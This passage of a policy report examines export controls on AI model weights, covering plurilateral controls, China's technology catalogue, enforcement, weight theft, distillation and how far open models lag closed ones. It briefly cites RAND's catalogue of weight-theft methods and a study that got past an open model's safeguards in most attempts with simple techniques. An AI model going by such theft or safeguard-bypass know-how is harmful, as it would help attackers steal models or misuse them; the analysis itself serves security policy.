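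A criterion based on training data could work for a model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses. It would be almost useless for a chatbot, because developers train chatbots on much of the public Internet, and the text from which a model learns to write software also helps it to attack software. A government that wants to control general-purpose models therefore has to rely on training compute, tests of ability, or both.

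If members chose a test of ability, they would benefit from showing a draft to security researchers and model developers before the plenary votes. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, which makes this awkward, but BIS published its proposal for DNA software six months before the Australia Group met. After listing intrusion software in 2013, members needed four years to correct the text, and Russia was still willing to agree to corrections then. A similar mistake in an entry for weights could now stay on the list for much longer.

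## Coordinated national controls outside the regimes

When Russia blocks an export control entry at Wassenaar, governments that support it have begun writing it into their own laws. In this approach, called plurilateral control, several like-minded states adopt matching text, and no state outside the group can veto it.

### Quantum computers and chipmaking equipment

Spain put quantum computers on a national control list in May 2023. That July, Japan extended its controls to 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands began requiring licenses for more of the machines that print circuits onto chips. France, the United Kingdom and Canada added quantum computers in 2024. Several of these lists set the same unusual threshold of 34 qubits (the units a quantum computer calculates with) and the same limits on errors. The governments presumably agreed on these numbers together,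 since Wassenaar's experts had already discussed quantum computers.

The United States followed on 6 September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) added quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items to its control list and required a license for every destination. According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, BIS would presume approval for Country Group A:1, which contains most Wassenaar members but not Russia. It would presume denial for countries such as China and Russia, and decide the rest case by case.

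BIS paired the requirement with a new license exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC). Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) treats the combination as a new plurilateral regime. BIS publishes a chart of eligible countries. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the exception covers exports to those countries, shipments among them and transfers within them.

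If Germany has an equivalent control on quantum computers, BIS marks Germany on the chart for that item, and a company in Colorado can ship one to Munich without a license. The customer in Munich can later send it to Madrid without US authorization if Spain is also on the chart for that item. Eligibility is determined item by item, so if Germany had not adopted the entry on a certain type of 3D printer, the company would still need a license to ship one to Munich.

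The first eligible countries were close Western European allies, Australia and Japan. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* describes the list as unsurprising. The new feature is that an excluded government can see how to join the list, which is by adopting the control. BIS gave no such instructions to the countries it left out of its 18 partners in January 2025.

### The EU's 500 series

The European Union took longer to act as a bloc. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists first, and the law firm Hogan Lovells warns that these may differ in language, legal form and coverage. French and Finnish exporters could therefore face different rules for the same machine despite sharing a single market.

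The Commission dealt with this in its 2025 update of the common list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the update included items that EU member states had endorsed but on which the regimes could not reach unanimity. The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025, and the Parliament and the Council had two months to object. It took effect on 15 November, about ten weeks after adoption but two and a half years after Spain's first list.

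Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls the new entries the "500 series". In other entries, the digit in the 5's position identifies the regime they came from.

Adding weights the same way would raise a legal problem, because the Commission may amend the list by itself only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. Pitet, a lawyer writing on the 2025 update, describes the additions as "additional commitments made by Member States under the Wassenaar Arrangement". That description fits quantum computers, but it would not obviously fit weights if nobody had ever proposed controlling them at Wassenaar. The Commission might then have to propose ordinary legislation, which takes much longer. Making a proposal at Wassenaar could therefore strengthen the Commission's legal case for adding weights, even if Russia blocked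 it.

### Who would have to take part

To control weights, the group would need to include the states where developers train the strongest models and those where they keep copies. Most of the obvious candidates already have laws that cover electronic transfers.

| Jurisdiction | Developers based there | Law covering electronic transfers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Export Administration Regulations |
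| European Union | Mistral (France) | EU dual-use regulation |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Export Control Order 2008 |
| Canada | Cohere | Export and Import Permits Act |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, Sakana AI | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| South Korea | Naver, LG AI Research | Foreign Trade Act |

A lack of legal authority is therefore not the main obstacle, though each country would have to name the model parameters themselves as the controlled item, as BIS did.

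A group of countries chosen for their AI developers would still leave out important hosts of data centers. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and the local company G42 announced a very large data center in 2025, belongs to none of the four supplier regimes. If American developers run their best models there, a control that covers Canada but not the Emirates has a serious gap. Either the Emirates would have to join the group, or members would have to keep licensing each copy of the weights sent there.

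Pillsbury lists the fields that the EU's 500 series covers: quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, advanced materials and coatings, 3D printing and some life-science tools. The list does not include AI models. The United Kingdom is to adopt similar controls. An exporter would still have to check each national list, because EU members, Japan, South Korea and Canada can all add their own entries. But the controls these governments agreed on between 2023 and 2025 largely covered equipment and the know-how behind it, so controlling weights would probably require new talks with each government.

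The United States would also have to adopt a new control, since it can hardly reward allies for matching one it has abolished. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, which had been dormant for eighteen months.

### An equivalence exception for weights

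Suppose that BIS nevertheless created a new entry for closed models trained with 10²⁷ or more operations, and that Japan copied it. BIS would mark Japan on its chart for that item. The Californian developer could then send its weights to Tokyo without a license, whether the recipient was its own subsidiary, a Japanese company or the Tokyo branch of an Indian bank. The headquarters test of January 2025 would have stopped the transfer to the bank branch, but an equivalence exception depends on the law of the destination country.

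It would also have addressed the EU's complaint about divided treatment. Once the entry was on the common EU list, all 27 members would apply it, and Poland would qualify on the same day as France. A French developer would probably not need a license to supply a Polish customer, because the EU does not require one for sending most dual-use items between member states.

The exception would remove only the American license requirement. To pass the weights to a company in Paris, the Japanese recipient would need Japan to have its own exception for France. To send them to Dubai, it would need a Japanese license and, because the weights came from the United States, an American one as well.

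Weights are a harder case than quantum computers in one respect. When BIS puts a country on the chart, it is trusting that country's export law. People would notice if a quantum computer disappeared from Munich, but a copy of a model there is safe only if the data center is, and German export law does not decide how many guards the building has or how fast data can leave it. The exception would therefore also need security conditions, like the ones BIS wrote in January 2025, and somebody in each country would have to inspect the sites, which would remove much of the exception's simplicity.

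Foreign employees also pose a difficulty because the EU has no general rule on deemed exports. BIS would have to decide whether a European law without such a rule was equivalent. In 2024 it reduced this problem by letting foreign employees who already had access to the newly controlled technology keep it, according to ArentFox Schiff. It also granted a general license, in return for annual reports, to certain advanced-chip projects already under way with companies in friendly countries, according to Wilson Sonsini. Similar terms for weights would spare a laboratory from locking out much of its research staff when the rule took effect.

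A group without Russia could agree to raise the threshold every year, which Wassenaar probably could not do. Each government would still have to change its own law, and the slowest would keep controlling models that the others no longer did. If BIS raised its threshold immediately and the EU needed ten weeks after the Commission's decision, the two lists would differ for at least ten weeks each year. BIS would then have to say whether the EU's temporarily stricter list still counted as equivalent. That list presumably would count, because the concern is with controls that are too loose.

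A small group of close allies would have a clear advantage over Wassenaar in writing the entry, because they could agree on a secret test of ability. The United States already shares material far more sensitive than its classified hacking benchmark with the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

### Washington's way of aligning allies

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked allies to follow American export controls and not to "backfill", meaning to sell what American companies may not. It proposed using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against allies that did. It also called for plurilateral controls on the "AI tech stack", so that the United States would not have to rely only on multilateral bodies. Elsewhere in the plan that stack includes models, but the concrete export proposals concerned chips and the equipment for making them.

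Congress has focused mostly on China and chips. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there, and Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced that May, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Neither bill would create a control-list entry for model weights that an ally could copy into its own list.

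BIS's November 2026 rule is closer to the Action Plan's threats than to the 2024 reward. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, which left partners no time to adopt parallel measures.

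The same rule affects models indirectly. Chips for a data center abroad now require a license if the data center rents a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS wants to stop those companies from training advanced models on American technology. If that works, they will produce fewer rival models, and no ally will need to pass a law.

Threats can get countries to comply with American rules on chips because so many of them want to buy American chips. Threats are less effective for weights, because few foreign companies are seeking a copy of Claude's weights, and a government that dislikes the terms can direct its companies to a model they can download. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which made no exception for allies, also did not help secure compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defenses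 instead. OpenAI is also American, so Washington could restrict it with the same kind of letter.

### China's technology catalogue

China has its own export controls, and since October 2026 it has had a draft entry that looks much like 4E091. It also keeps a catalogue of technologies, separate from its dual-use lists. According to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), one part of the catalogue lists technologies banned from export and a much longer part lists those that face restrictions.

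In August 2020 the Chinese government expanded the second part of the catalogue to include technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individuals. President Trump had just ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the recommendation algorithm was its most valuable part. The new entry meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm. The ministries kept the entry when they revised the catalogue in December 2023. The next revision, in July 2025, added technology for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that technology.

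In July 2026, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licenses for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

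It published a first answer on 16 October. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), together with the science ministry, proposed to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue and took comments until 15 November. The thresholds appear in Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*. The core technology of a large model falls under the restrictions if the model meets any one of these tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
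- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first test uses the US figure. The second covers Kimi K3, which the first probably misses, but it is crude for sparse models. The third resembles BIS's moving floor because a model can stop being controlled when others overtake it. It is also the hardest to plan for, since a company's model could enter the top ten just because a competitor did poorly that month.

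Another test depends on training data. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban"?* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, says that models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as a service could not leave the country. Those trained on "important data" would need permission, regardless of size.

Whether a company needs a license would depend on how it serves its customer. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which Rong names as a closed model above 2 trillion parameters. In CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry said that installing a restricted model on local machines abroad would count as a technology export, so Baidu would need a license to put ERNIE on the bank's servers. If Baidu ran the model in its own cloud abroad, it could get an automatic license. If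 the bank only queried the model through an API, Baidu would not need a license. BIS made nearly the same distinctions in January 2025.

The American and Chinese governments treat open release differently. The American rules do not cover published weights. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the released version of K3. But a company that wants to publish a new model above the thresholds would be exporting technology and would use an automatic license, which the ministry says will be granted more or less as soon as the company reports. This requirement is a light burden, but it gives officials a point at which they could one day refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can stop open releases, though it is not doing so now.

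Until the ministries finish revising the catalogue, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control. Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. Foreign control was at issue in the recent case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and by August the company was independent again, as Rong recounts.

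The Chinese ministry also promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, easier terms when they need technology for joint projects and training. Like the United States, China favors a group of countries, but a government qualifies by joining the organization rather than by copying China's controls.

### Whether a small group would be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain for itself, slow its rivals' access and share the benefits with countries that join. Yuyuan Tantian criticizes this as dividing the world into camps. Anthropic would gain commercially from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors.

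The argument is fairly strong for model weights. If the United States refuses to sell a machine tool, a German or Japanese company may offer one just as good, but only Anthropic has the weights of Claude Fable 5.1. Keeping those weights from a foreign intelligence service requires the cooperation only of the United States and any other countries that hold copies. In July 2026, the consultancy AKE's *China* (2026) reported that Moonshot and independent evaluators both placed only two model families ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both families were American, so the United States alone could then have controlled exports of the world's two leading model families.

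The same ranking supports the opposite view, because the model in third place is Chinese and anyone can download it. A hostile agency that cannot get Fable will use K3. Fortune put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of American models released in February and March 2026. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China commission that advises Congress, describes Chinese AI as organized around open development and rapid deployment, while the leading American laboratories concentrate on the most compute-intensive models. In its coverage of K3, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) presents open weights as affordable technology for poorer countries. Each license that a Western group refused would help promote open weights.

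The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals. A small group of countries can protect a lead of some months in the most dangerous abilities, and China's absence matters little until its models catch up. If the goal is to keep everyone from gaining an ability such as designing a pathogen, a few months' delay is worth much less, and a control that leaves out China, the main publisher of open models, fails.

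China's draft complicates the second view. If Beijing adopts it, Chinese companies will need permission to install their best closed models abroad, and the Indian bank that BIS would have refused in 2025 may have trouble getting ERNIE too. The United States and China could therefore restrict the same kind of file without signing an agreement. The ministry says the catalogue is not aimed at any country, and that China wants to work with others on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. But as long as Beijing grants automatic licenses for open releases, the bank can still download open Chinese models such as the next Kimi.

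## Whether a control on weights could be enforced

A government that requires licenses to export model weights, alone or with allies, needs a way to detect when a company sends them abroad without one. It will rarely be able to do so from network traffic. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link, ordinary in a data center, can send in about 13 minutes. Someone monitoring the link would see encrypted data equal in size to roughly 140 hours of 4K video, and data centers routinely send backups that large.

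Exports of machine tools and chips are easier to detect than exports of weights. A large machine tool weighs several tons. The exporter has to hire a freight company and fill in customs forms, the buyer usually needs the maker's engineers to install it, and a customs officer can open the crate. Chips are smaller, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, plus a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. A missing machine or chip also leaves a gap in someone's inventory, whereas a developer whose weights have gone abroad still has its own copy.

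The size of a weights file is more useful for enforcement inside the developer's own network than outside it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) argues that files of several terabytes are easier to protect from copying than smaller secrets. If a company keeps its weights on a few servers and measures the data leaving them, an unexplained transfer of a terabyte is easy to notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would therefore have to enforce a control mostly at the data center, using the developer's logs and reports from its staff.

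### Transfer, theft and reproduction

A license requirement works best when the developer sends the weights, whether deliberately or carelessly. Large developers have lawyers and want to stay on good terms with the government, so most would apply for a license or decide not to send the weights. The requirement would also make them more careful about whom they trust with the weights. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. Meta's LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with approved researchers. The other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. A license requirement would have reduced the number of foreign recipients in cases like these, but a domestic recipient can leak a file just as easily.

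Few developers want to hand their best weights to anyone, however, so a control would stop few transfers of this kind.

Thieves do not apply for export licenses, and someone who steals a model already faces prison for the theft. An additional export charge will not deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States. A license requirement can make theft harder only indirectly, by limiting how many copies exist abroad and setting security conditions for them. Limiting copies helps, since RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get in.

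A control on weights does not stop a foreign developer from training an equivalent model itself. Data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 include an example. xAI released Grok 4, a closed model, in July 2025, after training it with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in 4E091. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, after training it with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The two models have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On these estimates, Moonshot took about six months and a small fraction of the computation to match a model that 4E091 would have covered.

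The comparison with Grok 4 somewhat overstates Moonshot's advantage, because other American developers were more efficient than xAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both Grok 4 and K2.5 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. K2.5 still came close to GPT-5's score with only about a tenth of the computation, though Epoch AI marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

Part of the explanation is that training methods improve and spread. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. These improvements are much harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents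 and people's heads, and a researcher can reveal one in conversation. 4E091 covered only the parameters. A control on training methods would have to regulate what engineers tell one another, which would hinder research far more.

### How well developers protect their weights

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and identified 38 methods for stealing model weights. Most of these methods have worked in real attacks on other targets. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees. A $180 device disguised as a USB cable, for example, gives an attacker full control of a computer. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers each level should be able to stop.

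| Level | Attacks it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

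At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers and monitors every copy on its network. At SL3, even authorized staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, RAND adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. It defines "standard operations" at that level as those a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year.

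Developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun some SL4 work. This is one person's impression, and laboratories may have improved since. If it is roughly right, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal a frontier model without making it a top priority.

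Theft would be a serious problem for an export control. BIS could refuse every license to a Chinese company, and the Chinese government might steal the weights anyway. The risk of theft is also the best reason to have a control, provided that the control leads developers to protect their weights better. The 2025 rule imposed storage conditions, including caps on outgoing data, only on copies abroad. BIS could instead let a developer export weights only if the developer protected all its copies, including those in California, to an agreed level. BIS has made similar demands of the owners of approved data centers, asking for commitments that covered their whole corporate group.

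A developer could escape such a condition by keeping all its weights in its home country, so a general security law would be more reliable. Either way, someone would have to turn RAND's security levels into rules. RAND warns that the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and inspectors would need to judge whether a company could resist a criminal gang. The higher levels would also slow research, because they restrict how staff work with the model.

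### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a closed model through distillation, without access to its weights. RAND lists this among the ways to steal a model's abilities, along with extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's responses. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was very uncertain.

Distillation is cheap at late-2026 prices. Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Ten billion tokens from Opus 5.5 would therefore cost about $200,000, plus the cost of the questions. By comparison, RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. The ten billion tokens would be about 40 gigabytes of text, a twenty-fifth of the size of a trillion-parameter model. They would leave the developer's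 servers as millions of ordinary answers to paying customers.

A license requirement for weights does not cover those answers. The developer can limit how many questions each account can ask, which RAND recommends from SL3 upward, and look for customers whose questions resemble a training set, but a determined competitor can spread its questions over many accounts and resellers. The government could restrict access to the model itself, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but that cut off every foreign customer to stop a few.

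Distillation has limits that help a control work, and none of them apply to a thief who takes the weights before release. The competitor still needs a decent model of its own to start from and the chips to train it. Some developers show only a summary of their model's reasoning, which removes much of what the competitor's model could be trained on. The competitor also cannot begin until it has access to the developer's model, so distillation can shorten its delay but will not by itself put it ahead.

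### How far behind open models are

Refusing to export a closed model's weights achieves little if foreign buyers can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

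Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The lag is therefore shortest on the day of a release and grows until the next one. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So if every Chinese open model had been unavailable in December, a foreign buyer would have lost only about three months of progress.

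Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in hacking. The estimate is based on a version of Epoch AI's index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

Two governments have made their own measurements. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. CAISI, the American center that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, compared GLM-5.2, the June 2026 predecessor of GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models.

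| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the best, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

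The evidence is mixed on whether open models lag more in hacking than in general ability. Raschka's and Barry's figures together suggest that they do, as do Epoch AI's own two figures, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Much of the difference between Raschka's figure and Barry's may come from timing, since Epoch AI published its cyber figure on 16 October, nearly three weeks before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. If that model is good at hacking, the cyber gap may have narrowed since.

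The measured gap also depends on the test. AISI found a longer gap when models had to plan and carry out a whole attack than when they had to solve one problem at a time, though it considers the whole-attack results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Opus 5.5. It ranked ahead of Fable 5.1 there, but the two are tied on the index Raschka used. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests behind the score of 55, which cover skills such as scientific programming and reading long documents.

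Models may also score higher on tests whose questions their developers can look up. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. If open developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, most published estimates of the gap are too low.

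Finally, Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to everyone, and laboratories have other models that no outsider has seen. Public models are the right comparison for judging what a customer could buy instead, but they understate the lead a thief could gain, because weights are worth stealing from the day training ends.

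### What a few months are worth

Critics of a control can point out that it would, at best, delay foreign access to comparable models by two to ten months. A foreign ministry that BIS refuses in January can download an equally good open model by the summer. Companies would have to pay for lawyers and would lose customers, and a supplier regime would take longer to adopt the control than open developers take to match any particular model.

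But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In one of AISI's simulated networks, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. In AISI's 2026 testing, a version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both networks AISI was then using. AISI called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

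Defenders can use the time before comparable open models arrive. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview before an open model with comparable skills arrived about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which has reason to present its limited release as a success, and finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. But defenders did need a head start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could identify the flaws from the code and exploit them before users received the fixes.

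That five-month head start came from Anthropic's choice to limit the release, not from a license requirement. Anthropic's commercial interests would also have led it to keep the weights. A control matters in such a case only if someone would otherwise have stolen the weights or passed them on. If a hostile agency had stolen Mythos Preview in April, defenders would have lost most of their head start over that agency, perhaps without knowing it.

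The short lead is therefore a good argument against refusing an Indian bank a model that it will soon be able to match with a free download, especially as Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques. There is still good reason to make developers guard their newest weights, because theft does the most damage in the first months. This evidence best supports a control that requires strict security and expires for each model as open models catch up. BIS attempted the expiry with its moving floor. Even such a control would do little more than delay the spread of an ability such as designing a pathogen.

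### Weights compared with chips

Controls on chips fail gradually. If smugglers get a tenth of the chips a country wanted to buy, the country can do about a tenth of the computing it had planned. A control on weights can block 99 attempts to steal a model and then fail completely on the next, because a stolen copy is as good as the original and the thief can make more. But smuggled chips stay useful for years, while a stolen model loses most of its special value once an equally good one is available to download. The victim of a single theft therefore loses little more than its lead.

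Chip controls also affect foreign developers that train their own models, which a control on weights cannot do. It is hard to tell how well chip controls work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in December 2026 a Chinese model was still only about three months behind. Without the restrictions, Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might have had less reason to become so efficient.

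Chip controls are less effective against someone who already has the weights. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold a one-terabyte model, and a few more would run it comfortably. Chip controls could still keep a thief from running thousands of copies at once, but a small team of hackers or chemists would not need that many. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

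Poor security for model weights also weakens the controls on chips. If a government cannot buy the roughly 29,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but can steal the trained weights and obtain twenty H100s to run them, it avoids the most expensive step that chip controls were supposed to block.

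## What a multilateral control would mean for open release

If a supplier regime or a group of allies added closed weights to its control list and kept the usual public-domain exemption, developers could probably keep publishing models much as they do now. But weights are still private when the upload starts, so a government can exempt a file that anyone can already download and still require a license for the upload that first makes it available.

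### First publication as an export

The United States controls neither the published file nor the act of publishing it, so a scientist may send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a license. But if a researcher cuts a dangerous method from a paper for security reasons, the EAR cover the method from then on, according to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of official answers.

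British rules are stricter about the steps before publication. *Export controls applying to academic research*, the UK government's guidance, states that research is not in the public domain until the public can read it. A scientist who sends a controlled paper abroad for peer review or publication needs a license, which lapses once the paper is published. HEECA (2022), which advises British universities on export controls, considers posting a paper on an open preprint server uncontrolled but warns that sharing it with a foreign reviewer first may need a license. The two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile when the preprint server is abroad. Imperial College London adds that publishing controlled technology to get around export controls might be a crime. That would be a concern for a developer that posted its weights because it could not get a license for one customer.

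The Netherlands went furthest, requiring an export license for a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Many Dutch officials wanted to block his paper but had no law for the purpose, so the government told him he needed an export license to publish it. Publishing without one could have brought up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012.

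His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court anyway. It argued that the work was basic research and that the methods were already public. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges rejected the first argument because making the virus airborne was "a practical goal". In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because the center already had its license and so had no case to bring. Whether the Dutch government could demand a license is therefore still unsettled, though the government thinks it can.

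A company that trains a model to sell would have a weaker claim to be doing basic research than Fouchier did. EU guidance is consistent with the Dutch case. Research Professional News' *Universities must screen data, preprints and papers on sensitive technologies* reports that the European Commission told universities in 2021 to check such material before sharing it. So two members of a regime could adopt the same public-domain note and still disagree about whether a developer needed permission to upload its weights.

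### Published items that stay controlled

BIS already keeps control of two kinds of published file. Both exceptions are in the eCFR's section on publication.

The EAR has special rules for published encryption software. For many years, anyone who posted encryption source code had to email BIS its web address or a copy. Since 2021, BIS has required this only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods. Other encryption source code is outside the EAR as soon as it is public. A compiled program is outside the EAR only if its source code is also public and meets the same conditions, so an encryption program can remain controlled even though anyone can download it.

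That condition could be adapted to weights, which resemble a compiled program more than source code. For example, a regime could exempt published weights only if the developer also published its safety tests or a description of the training data.

In *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, BIS says it controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any informational value it may have. A government could justify controls on model weights in much the same way.

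The other exception covers files for making guns. A file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver stays under the EAR even after someone posts it online. The exception does not cover drawings and descriptions that a person would have to turn into machine instructions. BIS included it in a January 2020 rule that moved many firearms from the State Department's control to its own, but 20 states and the District of Columbia persuaded a court to block the change for these files. An appeals court lifted the block in April 2021, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). BIS took control of the files the following month.

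The gun rule is the closer precedent for a ban on publishing weights, because gun files and weights files are both ready to load into a machine. But the rule covers a narrow class of files with one use, and few businesses outside the gun trade need them.

### One release under three designs

Suppose a company in Paris has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations and wants to publish the weights. Suppose also that Wassenaar has listed weights at the illustrative threshold of 10²⁷ operations, and that the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have written the entry into law. Two weeks before the release, the company wants to send one copy to security testers in London and another to a cloud company in Singapore, which will offer the model from release day. That day, the Paris company will also upload the weights to an American hosting company's server in Virginia.

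| Design of the entry | What the company needs in order to publish | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the public-domain exemption | Nothing, if France treats publication as the United States does | Anyone may pass them on |
| Removes the exemption above the threshold | A French license, which it would probably not get | Owners may keep them but need a license to send them abroad |
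| Requires a test first | A pass from a government laboratory | Anyone may pass them on |

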